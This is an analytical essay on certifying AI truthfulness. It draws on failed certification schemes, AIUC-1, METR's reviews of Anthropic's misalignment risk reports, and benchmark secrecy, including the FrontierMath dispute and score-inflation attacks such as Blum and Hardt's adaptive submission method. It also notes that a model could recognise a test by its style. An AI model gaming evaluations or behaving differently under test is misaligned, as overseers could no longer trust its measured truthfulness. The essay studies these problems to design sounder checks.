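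Edelman expected a seal to attract less trustworthy members over time, because respectable early members give it a good name that others can exploit. TRUSTe's membership fits this prediction. SiteAdvisor gave an untrustworthy rating to none of the 28 sites that were members in January 1998, but to 3.4% of the 1,554 that were members in January 2006. Edelman had no data on the sites' behavior in earlier years, so he assumed they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

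Edelman's web page about the research, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, includes TRUSTe's reply that the results reflected peculiarities of SiteAdvisor's ratings. The objection has some force, since TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send or forbid programs bundled with advertising software, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But he answered that no informed customer would want to deal with such sites. A test address given to one of them, Maxmoolah, had received 485 emails a week as a result.

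TRUSTe also responded about the four sites Edelman had singled out. It said that two no longer held certificates, that it had listed a third by mistake, and that the fourth was due for further tests. Edelman replied that the first two had held their certificates for at least 13 and 8 months, and that some of the mistaken listings had stayed up for 17 months or longer.

Complex websites can fail an automatic test in more ways than simple ones, and they may be more likely to want a seal. When Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, the link between TRUSTe's seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant.

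A rival scheme, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail, and SiteAdvisor rated only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine members in the sample untrustworthy. With so few cases, the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. The stricter review may have kept bad sites out, but the scheme had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

TRUSTe seldom corrected its mistakes. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to require a member to change anything. In 2014, TRUSTe agreed to settle a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint that it had skipped promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It paid $200,000, less than $200 for each review it had allegedly skipped. An expiry date on a truthfulness certificate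 would not protect anyone if the certifier renewed the certificate without retesting the system.

### Fees from the company under review

Edelman points out that a certifier earns a fee for a certificate and nothing for a refusal. Suppose that refusing a bad product would cost a certifier F in present and future fees. If it approves the product, there is a probability q that the mistake comes to light, at a cost of C in fines, damages and lost reputation. Approval then pays whenever

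F > q × C

If the fees are worth $250,000, the chance of exposure is 2% and exposure would cost $5 million, the expected cost of approving is $100,000, which is less than the fees. A certifier can make the same decision without calculating this, because staff who raise fewer objections keep more clients.

Credit ratings are the best-known case. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely investors are to get their money back. Investors once paid for these grades, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies and banks that issued the bonds. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the three large agencies, had given its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

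The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, as well as flawed computer models, the agencies' pursuit of market share, too few staff and weak public oversight. Payment by the issuer cannot be the whole explanation, because ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better under the same arrangement. A likely reason is that ordinary companies issue bonds only occasionally, whereas a few investment banks brought the agencies a steady stream of mortgage deals and could take the next one to a competitor. An AI certifier would be in a similar position to the agencies rating mortgage deals, since a handful of developers make most of the leading models.

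The freedom to choose a certifier does damage even if every certifier is honest. Suppose that an untruthful system has a 30% chance of passing any one certifier's test, and that its developer can try three certifiers whose mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them approves it is

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 0.66

Almost all truthful systems would also pass at least one of the three tests. If half of the applicants are truthful, the probability that a certified system is truthful falls from 0.76 to about 0.60. A register of every application, including failed ones, would let buyers see which systems had needed three attempts.

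Fines can come too late to change this calculation. Standard & Poor's, another large rating agency, agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle US lawsuits over its ratings, about eight years after the mortgage market began to collapse.

### Implants that the inspector did not inspect

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants secretly filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. Under EU law, PIP could put the CE mark on its implants only after an authorised private body had assessed the company. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, for the assessment.

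TÜV Rheinland assessed the implants' design documents and PIP's quality control system. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier's staff made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008. They never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone. The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

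Courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was also at fault. It argued that PIP had deceived it and that it had done what the rules required. The EU court held that a certifier like TÜV Rheinland has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a product may break the rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by about 2,700 women.

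A patient who saw the CE mark would reasonably have thought that TÜV Rheinland had assessed the implant itself. It had mostly assessed the manufacturer's procedures, which PIP could falsify for a few days at a time. ISO/IEC 42001 is a close equivalent for AI. A company can be certified for how it manages AI even though no auditor has checked whether its chatbot's answers are true. The certificate is useful to buyers who understand this, but others could easily read "certified AI company" on a website as a claim about the answers.

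After the scandal, the EU tightened its rules with a 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. Surprise tests are much easier for an AI system that anyone can use, because the certifier can open an ordinary customer account and ask questions without telling the developer.

### Boeing's work on its own certificate

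The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but the law allows it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA relied heavily on this arrangement for the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was pointing dangerously high. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

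Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. During development, it extended the software to low speeds and gave it much more power to move the aircraft's tail. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the extension, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

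The US House Transportation Committee concluded in a 2020 report that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA had good reasons to delegate certification work to Boeing, whose engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could. The agency did not have enough staff to check everything, and flying had become steadily safer over the decades in which it delegated work to manufacturers. The arrangement failed on the 737 MAX partly because the FAA depended on Boeing to report which changes were important.

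A truthfulness certifier would face the same temptation. The developer already has the testing software, the computing power and access to the model's internals, so it would be cheap to let the developer run the test and report the score. It would be cheaper still to let the developer decide which updates need a new test. The certifier can check a reported score by repeating a sample of the questions itself. It is harder to check a developer's decision that an update is too minor to need a new test, because the certifier may not know there was an update.

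### An experiment that changed who pays

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much difference a better arrangement makes, which these cases cannot show. Plants there that are likely to pollute heavily must have a yearly environmental audit, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

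For these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were. The remaining plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in their chimney gases. Independent measurements put the share at 59%. Even if every plant the auditors failed really was over the limit, they had passed 52 of every 59 plants that should have failed, or 88%. In that case, a clean report raised the probability that a plant met the limit only slightly, from 41% for a plant picked at random to 44% (41/93).

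Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

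The experiment introduced these changes together, so its results don't show which one mattered most. In the earlier formula, random assignment and central payment reduce F, because an auditor no longer loses a client by reporting a violation. Repeat measurements raise q. A regulator could also raise C, for instance by making certifiers liable for negligent approvals, as Edelman recommends.

AI regulators could adapt this by collecting a levy from developers and assigning a certifier to each system at random. A second team could then mark a random fifth of the answers again. Suppose that a lenient certifier has wrongly accepted 20 false answers. The chance that the second team's sample contains none of them is

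0.8^20 ≈ 0.01

The second team would therefore almost always find some of the mistakes, at least if they were factual errors that any competent marker would recognise. A second team would not help if the developer had tuned the system to the test, because both teams would be marking the same unrepresentative answers. Random assignment also requires several certifiers able to test any system, and a government to impose it, because a developer that takes part voluntarily can leave if it dislikes the certifier it gets.

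### AIUC-1 and its insurer

AIUC-1, the existing certificate that comes closest to covering truthfulness, concentrates several of these roles in one company. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or issuing refunds. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, in July 2026, reproduces the standard's requirements. Three of them concern hallucinations:

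- The company must have safeguards against hallucinated output. Examples include fact-checking, citations and flags on uncertain answers.
- Outside experts must test for hallucinations at least every three months.
- The company must have a plan for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss, with a named person responsible.

None of these requirements sets a maximum rate of hallucinations. A certificate therefore shows that a company has safeguards and submits to tests, but not that its agent's falsehood rate is below a particular figure. The quarterly tests are frequent for certification and would catch many harmful updates that a yearly audit would miss. But their scope depends on a list of risks that the company writes itself.

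In the annual assessment for AIUC-1 certification, auditors accredited by AIUC examine the company's controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests and then decides whether to issue the certificate. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC also wrote the standard and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and thinks the closest precedent is the way credit ratings were paid for. The company under review also chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to certify. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

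AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would have to pay claims if certified agents caused losses. This is a better safeguard than the rating agencies had. In the formula, it makes a wrong approval costly even if the public never hears about it.

But the safeguard works only for falsehoods that lead to an insurance claim. If an agent promises a customer a refund that the company does not owe, someone may file a claim. If it gives thousands of people a slightly wrong account of their legal rights, most of them will never find out, and AIUC will pay nothing. An insurer can also profit from a risky system by charging a higher premium, and someone who sees only the certificate would not know this. The founders' argument is therefore strongest for large financial errors and weak for the small, scattered falsehoods that a truthfulness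 certificate is mainly supposed to prevent.

AIUC is open about much of this. It declares its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". It also wants regulators to make clear that certification does not guarantee safety. BSI, which audits companies' controls for AIUC-1, is bolder in its sales material. It advertises that the certificate helps companies show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". A customer is much more likely to read that sentence than the list of requirements.

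### Governments call for auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies also agreed to have outsiders assess whether their controls work, so Basu (2026) is a little harsh in summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

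The accord does not specify who qualifies as an outside assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She adds that customers might mistake a favourable but narrow report for a broad endorsement, much as patients could misread the CE mark on PIP's implants. Her description of the gap is accurate, though stricter qualifications would probably benefit the firm she runs, Schellman, which sells such assessments and was the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1.

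The UK government began with the assessors, planning to work with the AI assurance industry on a code of ethics and a description of the skills that assessors need. This would address part of what the American accord leaves open. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. Independent firms made up a fairly small part of the market.

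But the roadmap also treats assurance as a way to build confidence in AI and encourage its adoption. An assurance firm can do this by approving systems that deserve it, or simply by approving many systems. A government that judged the scheme by the industry's growth would not notice the difference. The share of applicants that fail and the results of repeat tests would be more informative measures.

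### An outside opinion that stated its limits

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports without issuing any certificate. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

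A newsletter heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions both the reviewers' doubts about the method and their agreement that the risk was low. A pass/fail certificate would have had to reduce these to a single verdict.

Jurkovic and colleagues also acknowledged the limits of their review, which they described as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after its comments. But even an unused veto is a problem, because readers may never learn of the reviews that a company has blocked. If a truthfulness certifier accepted such a term, the public record could contain only favourable results.

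METR obtained better terms for its next review. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive private data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the text, but METR could disclose any removals and whether they mattered to its findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. When Anthropic planned changes to an earlier report that METR had criticised, METR (2026) published its original review beside the updated one and explained the differences. A certifier could do the same when a developer fixes faults during an assessment, so that buyers can see what the first test found.

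*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Both points are serious, and the second would apply to any certifier that depends on a developer's permission. However, METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic, whereas TRUSTe hardly ever criticised its members.

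Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She would rather have companies publish their evidence than have the public rely on an evaluator's private judgement. Certifiers of truthfulness have an easier task, at least for plain factual questions, because they can state a claim such as "fewer than 2% of these answers were false" and check it. They could also publish a sample of the answers with the marks they gave, so outsiders could find mistakes without trusting the certifier or the company that paid it.

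## Can hidden and rotating tests stop tuning to the test?

A certifier that publishes its questions lets outsiders check its work, but it also lets developers learn the answers. The usual compromise is to keep questions secret while they are in use and replace them regularly. Researchers have long tested machine-learning systems on hidden data, and *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) concludes that this largely worked before large language models, despite some abuse. Secrecy is harder with language models because they can learn from almost any text that reaches their developers, and the certifier has to send each question to a model that usually runs on the developer's servers.

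### How a hidden test works

A certifier could run a hidden test in five steps:

1. It writes more questions than it needs, has a second person check each answer, and draws the test from this pool at random.
2. It keeps the questions and answers from the developer, but publishes the topics, the scoring rules and the pass mark.
3. The developer commits to one version of its system, and the certifier runs that version under conditions fixed in advance.
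4. The certifier marks the answers and releases only the result, without revealing which answers were wrong.
5. It retires the questions after a set period or number of uses, and then publishes them.

*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a similar sealed exam and argues that it needs both hidden questions and standard conditions, because developers could otherwise tune their systems to the questions or choose favourable conditions. Developers must also commit to one version beforehand, or they could try several and report only the best.

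### Questions that reach the developer

When a certifier questions a commercial model over the internet, the developer receives every question in readable form. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that contracts and promises not to keep logs still require trust, because the questions could end up in later training by accident. The developer does not receive the answer key, but it could look up the answers. At ten minutes per question, one person could answer 1,000 factual questions in about a month of full-time work.

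Deliberately searching logs for test questions would be risky for an AI company. One commenter on the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* put the odds at at least two to one against OpenAI doing so, citing bad publicity, possible whistleblowers and internal privacy rules. The commenter had, however, become less confident of this than before.

A certifier could use a customer account to hide its questions among ordinary traffic, but it would then have less control over which version of the model answered. *Double Blind Evals* instead proposes running the test in a hardware enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts what it processes. The developer sends the model and the certifier sends the questions, both through encrypted connections, and neither sees what the other sent. Both must trust the hardware, and the developer must let a copy of the model, its most valuable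 asset, leave its own machines.

### The FrontierMath dispute

The people who write a test, or pay for it, can also compromise its secrecy. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished maths problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. The next month, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day.

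The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems followed strict secrecy rules, including not discussing the problems by email, but Epoch did not actively tell them who was paying. According to the post, most of them probably expected only Epoch to have the problems.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that it could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set and would give OpenAI the problems but not the solutions.

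Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used the data to guide o3's development at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

These assurances did not satisfy the critics. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argued that a company could keep such a promise and still gain an advantage by using the problems to check its training methods. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that Epoch had sent muddled messages about the holdout set, because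 one official implied that it already existed while Glazer said the team was still building it. Romer also objected that OpenAI would own the 50 new problems. A company that had the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them.

None of these critics showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But outsiders could not tell from the 25.2% score whether it had, and they could not read the agreement on which the score's credibility depended. A certifier could avoid this by barring developers from owning or commissioning the test, and by disclosing who has access to it before publishing any score. Epoch now discloses on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

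### What repeated scores reveal

Even if nobody leaks a question, a developer who can retake the test learns something from each score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions in which entrants see a score after every submission. For a test of *n* true/false statements, it works as follows:

1. Submit *k* sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that scored at least 50%.
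3. For each statement, give the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance would predict. The advantage is tiny, but a majority vote combines many such advantages, so the final score exceeds the true accuracy by an amount that grows roughly in proportion to

√(k/n)

With 1,000 statements, the expected results are:

| Random submissions | Final score on the hidden test | Accuracy on new statements |
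|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 50% |
| 400 | 64% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 50% |

The developer could tune to the test without seeing its statements. It could write rules that arbitrarily label any statement "true" or "false" based on its wording, submit the rules one at a time, and combine those that happen to score best.

The damage comes from using earlier scores to build the next submission. If the developer had to choose all 400 versions before seeing any scores, there would be at least a 95% chance that every score was within 7 points of its true value. The possible error would grow very slowly with the number of versions, k, in proportion to √(ln k / n).

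A developer can make the same mistake in good faith. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which a simulated analyst tried to predict a yes/no label from 10,000 attributes. Both were random, so no method could be expected to be right more than half of the time. The analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label, dropped those that failed a check against 10,000 hidden cases, and combined the best 500. Although this looks like responsible practice, the resulting predictor scored over 63% on the same hidden cases. An AI developer who keeps every small adjustment that raises the score on a hidden test does much the same thing.

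Real competitions often show less tuning to the test than the √(k/n) formula allows. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a contest on the competition website Kaggle. The leading entries did about as well on data kept out of the public ranking as on the data used for it. The formula describes what a determined entrant could achieve, which is the safer assumption when a valuable certificate is at stake.

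### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a way to answer many queries from the same hidden data without giving much away. Adapted to a truthfulness test, it would need a public practice set and a hidden set of similar questions. The developer reports a version's practice score, and the certifier compares it with the hidden score:

- If the two are close, the certifier simply confirms the practice score.
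- If they differ by more than a threshold, it reveals the hidden score with a small random error added, and deducts one from a budget of corrections.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 1 percentage point. If a version has falsehood rates of 2.0% on the practice set and 2.6% on the hidden set, the certifier would normally report 2.0%. If the rates are 1.0% and 4.0%, the certifier might report 4.1%, which would use up one correction. The certifier also varies the threshold slightly at random so that the developer cannot work out the hidden score by probing for the exact cut-off.

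The method's guarantee concerns *m* queries and a budget of *B* corrections. If every answer is to be within τ of the truth, the number of hidden questions needed grows approximately as

ln(m) × √B / τ²

ignoring smaller terms. Since *m* appears only inside a logarithm, the developer can make an enormous number of queries as long as few of them need correcting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies the cap on corrections as a limit of the method and proposes an alternative that can test a wider class of hypotheses.

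The guarantee requires too many questions for a certifier to rely on it directly. With the constants in the proof, a certifier would need about 55 million questions to have a 95% chance of keeping 100 answers within 5 points of the truth, on a budget of ten corrections. Dwork and colleagues say their constants are not meant for direct use. In their experiment, the method prevented the false 63% result with only 10,000 hidden cases, at settings the proof does not cover. But those settings allowed errors of up to 4 points, which would make the method useless for a certificate that allows false answers to 4% of questions.

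### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. The certifier publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old one. It also rounds each new score to a multiple of the step. With a step of 0.5 points, five successive versions might produce these results:

| Version | Measured falsehood rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
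| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 4.0% |

The developer cannot tell whether versions 2 and 4 scored slightly better or much worse than the ones before them, so it cannot build up a higher score from small lucky gains. A large lucky gain can still raise the score, but later versions must then beat that higher score.

With a suitable step, the error is at most proportional to

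(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On a test of 4,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 400 doubles √(k/n) but raises the Ladder's error bound by less than 4%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee a worst-case error below about √(ln k / n). In a simulated attack with 4,000 hidden answers, the usual method of publishing every score became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed small even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to exploit it. On real Kaggle submissions, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original one, so honest entrants lost little.

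Choosing the step is difficult, so a second form of the Ladder sets it automatically, based on how much the old and new versions of a system differ. Suppose that on 40 of 1,000 questions exactly one of the two versions answers falsely, and they agree on the rest. The new version must then lower the rate of false answers by more than about 0.63 percentage points. Correcting 23 false answers and introducing 17 new ones would not be enough, but correcting 24 and introducing 16 would. This is a lenient test, and Blum and Hardt describe it as mainly a rule of thumb.

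A developer could get around the Ladder by entering under several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed to keep the error small grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require about ten times as many. A certifier could respond by treating all of a company's subsidiaries as one applicant.

For a certificate, the certifier could reveal even less. If it says only "fail" until a system passes, a developer building a tenth version has learned nothing about the questions from testing except that nine versions failed. If each untruthful version has a 1% chance of passing, ten attempts raise the chance of a wrongful certificate to at most 10%. Buyers would still benefit from a measured error rate, which the certifier could publish once, with the certificate, before testing the next version on new questions.

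### Ways to rotate the questions

The simplest way to rotate a test is to replace its questions on a schedule. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of about 1,000 questions in subjects such as maths, coding and language. Each monthly update replaces a sixth of the questions on average, so the whole test turns over in about six months. New questions stay private for a month.

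That leaves five-sixths of the test public at any time. A developer who trained a system on all the public answers could cut its measured falsehood rate from 6% to 1% without making it more truthful elsewhere. A certifier could count only the private sixth, but 167 questions are too few for a precise result. If the true rate were 4%, the measured rate would typically be off by about 1.5 points. A certifier would therefore need an entirely unpublished set each time, or a much larger pool.

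Questions about events after a system's training can't have been in its training data. But asking about last week's election mainly tests whether a system can search the web or will say it lacks the information. LiveBench usually avoids this by supplying the new material. Its tasks include correcting spelling mistakes inserted into recent scientific abstracts and reordering the shuffled plot summary of a new film. A certifier could similarly ask a system to summarize a new article and count the false statements in the summary. This would not show whether the system gets older facts wrong, such as drug doses, which often matter most.

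Generating variants of a question takes less work than writing new questions. LiveBench's program, for example, can keep producing new logic puzzles by changing the names and conditions, but a developer who works out the pattern can generate the same puzzles for training. Facts about the world are also harder to vary than puzzles. A certifier cannot change the boiling point of ethanol, so it has to reword the question or ask about another substance.

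Many benchmarks pair a public practice set with a restricted private one, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The industry consortium MLCommons does this in its AILuminate safety benchmark. The practice set shows developers what format to expect, so that a system does not fail just because it adds a few extra words to an answer. A commenter on the FrontierMath post noted that the ARC Prize, which tests reasoning with puzzles, also has two non-public versions of its test. An organiser with two hidden sets can send one to commercial models, whose developers might keep it, and reserve the other for a later check.

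### Do hidden questions lower scores?

White and colleagues cite research in which models did far worse on programming problems published after their training than on older ones. Among the older problems, models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, where programmers share code. Newer problems may be harder and popular ones easier, so these results do not prove that the models had memorised answers. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison between an existing school maths test and new questions that researchers wrote to resemble it. The comparison suggested that several models were overfitted to the original test.

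The evidence from older image-recognition systems is different. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* describes research in which systems' scores on new images, collected in the same way as those in two famous tests, closely tracked their scores on the original images. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but researchers have attributed the drop to differences between the images, not to years of reusing the tests.

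The two findings are compatible. Developers of image systems used scores from the same tests for years, but didn't normally train their systems on the test images. Language models may have been trained on the test questions. If so, keeping questions out of training data matters more than limiting how often developers see a score, though a certifier can do both.

### Keeping each round equally difficult

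New questions make results harder to compare over time. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on ten new research problems each round. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported in June that the best model had solved six or seven problems in the second batch. In the third, a system called ProofCouncil solved nine, two more than before, according to First Proof (2026). The project concluded that leading systems had improved. That is plausible, but the new batch may have been easier. The gain could also be luck, since a system with a 70% chance of solving each problem would solve at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time.

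A certifier can separate these explanations by keeping a few old systems unchanged and testing them on every new set of questions. If their average falsehood rate was 4% on the old questions and is 5% on the new ones, the new set is harder, and a pass mark of 4% should rise to about 5%. This works only if developers keep old versions available, and they often don't.

The rule for retiring questions matters too. LiveBench removes the oldest and easiest tasks first, which helps it distinguish between the best models but lowers the score of a system that hasn't changed. If a certifier did the same and kept its pass mark fixed, its standard would become stricter without anyone deciding to raise it.

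### Mistakes in secret questions

Secrecy also hides the certifier's mistakes. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch reported that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, changed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

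Only twelve of FrontierMath's current problems are public, so most mathematicians could not have noticed the errors. But publishing the rest might not have exposed them quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public, and OpenAI's audit still found serious faults in it about a year and a half after its release. FrontierMath's problems are also exceptionally hard to check, so questions about everyday facts should contain fewer mistakes.

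One alternative is a test without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 maths problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there was no known solution to leak. Software checks any proof. Each of the five models had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* describes a related test that drops a problem once anyone solves it. A truthfulness certifier can't use this design for established facts, because it has to know the truth before it can mark an answer false.

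### Can a developer contest a secret test?

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) objects that private benchmarks give a curator sole control over access, updates and scoring. A developer who fails can't show that a question was ambiguous without seeing it. After the FrontierMath corrections, a developer would also have good reason to suspect the answer key.

Publishing the test afterwards answers much of this objection. First Proof released its third batch of problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the system logs on the day it announced the results. Thirty experts had graded the solutions without knowing which system wrote them. The project can publish this much because it needs only ten new problems each time. A commenter on the FrontierMath post, citing Epoch's job advertisements, said each problem paid $300 to $1,000. At those rates, replacing 1,000 questions would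 cost $300,000 to $1 million, though ordinary factual questions should be much cheaper to write.

A certifier with less money could publish a random tenth of the questions after each round. If 30 of 1,000 answers in the key were wrong, the published tenth would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Outsiders could then estimate how reliable the key was for the 900 questions that stayed secret.

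An independent reviewer could also examine disputed answers in confidence. If a system failed with 45 false answers when the limit was 40, the reviewer would have only 45 questions to check, and overturning five would be enough for a pass. But appeals would correct only answers wrongly marked false, because no developer will complain that the certifier accepted a false one. The reviewer should therefore also check a sample of accepted answers, including some from systems that passed.

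### What secrecy leaves untouched

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that a private test removes only one cause of inflated scores. Scores also depend on the software around the model, the effort put into getting good answers from it, and the questions the tester samples. For example, according to a comment from Epoch in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI announced two FrontierMath scores for o3-mini, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%, while Epoch's own test gave 11%. Epoch did not know exactly how OpenAI had obtained the higher score, but suggested extra computation, tools or majority voting, none of which hiding the questions would prevent.

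Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop a developer from making a system refuse hard ones, or from releasing a different version from the one that passed. It doesn't stop a model from recognising the test by its style either.

The most serious remaining problem is tuning to the kind of question on the test. In the earlier example, a system's falsehood rate fell from 6% to 2% on the test but only to 5% in ordinary use. If every rotation used new questions of the same kind, the certifier would measure about 2% each time. These stable results would look reassuring, even though each one understated the 5% rate in ordinary use.

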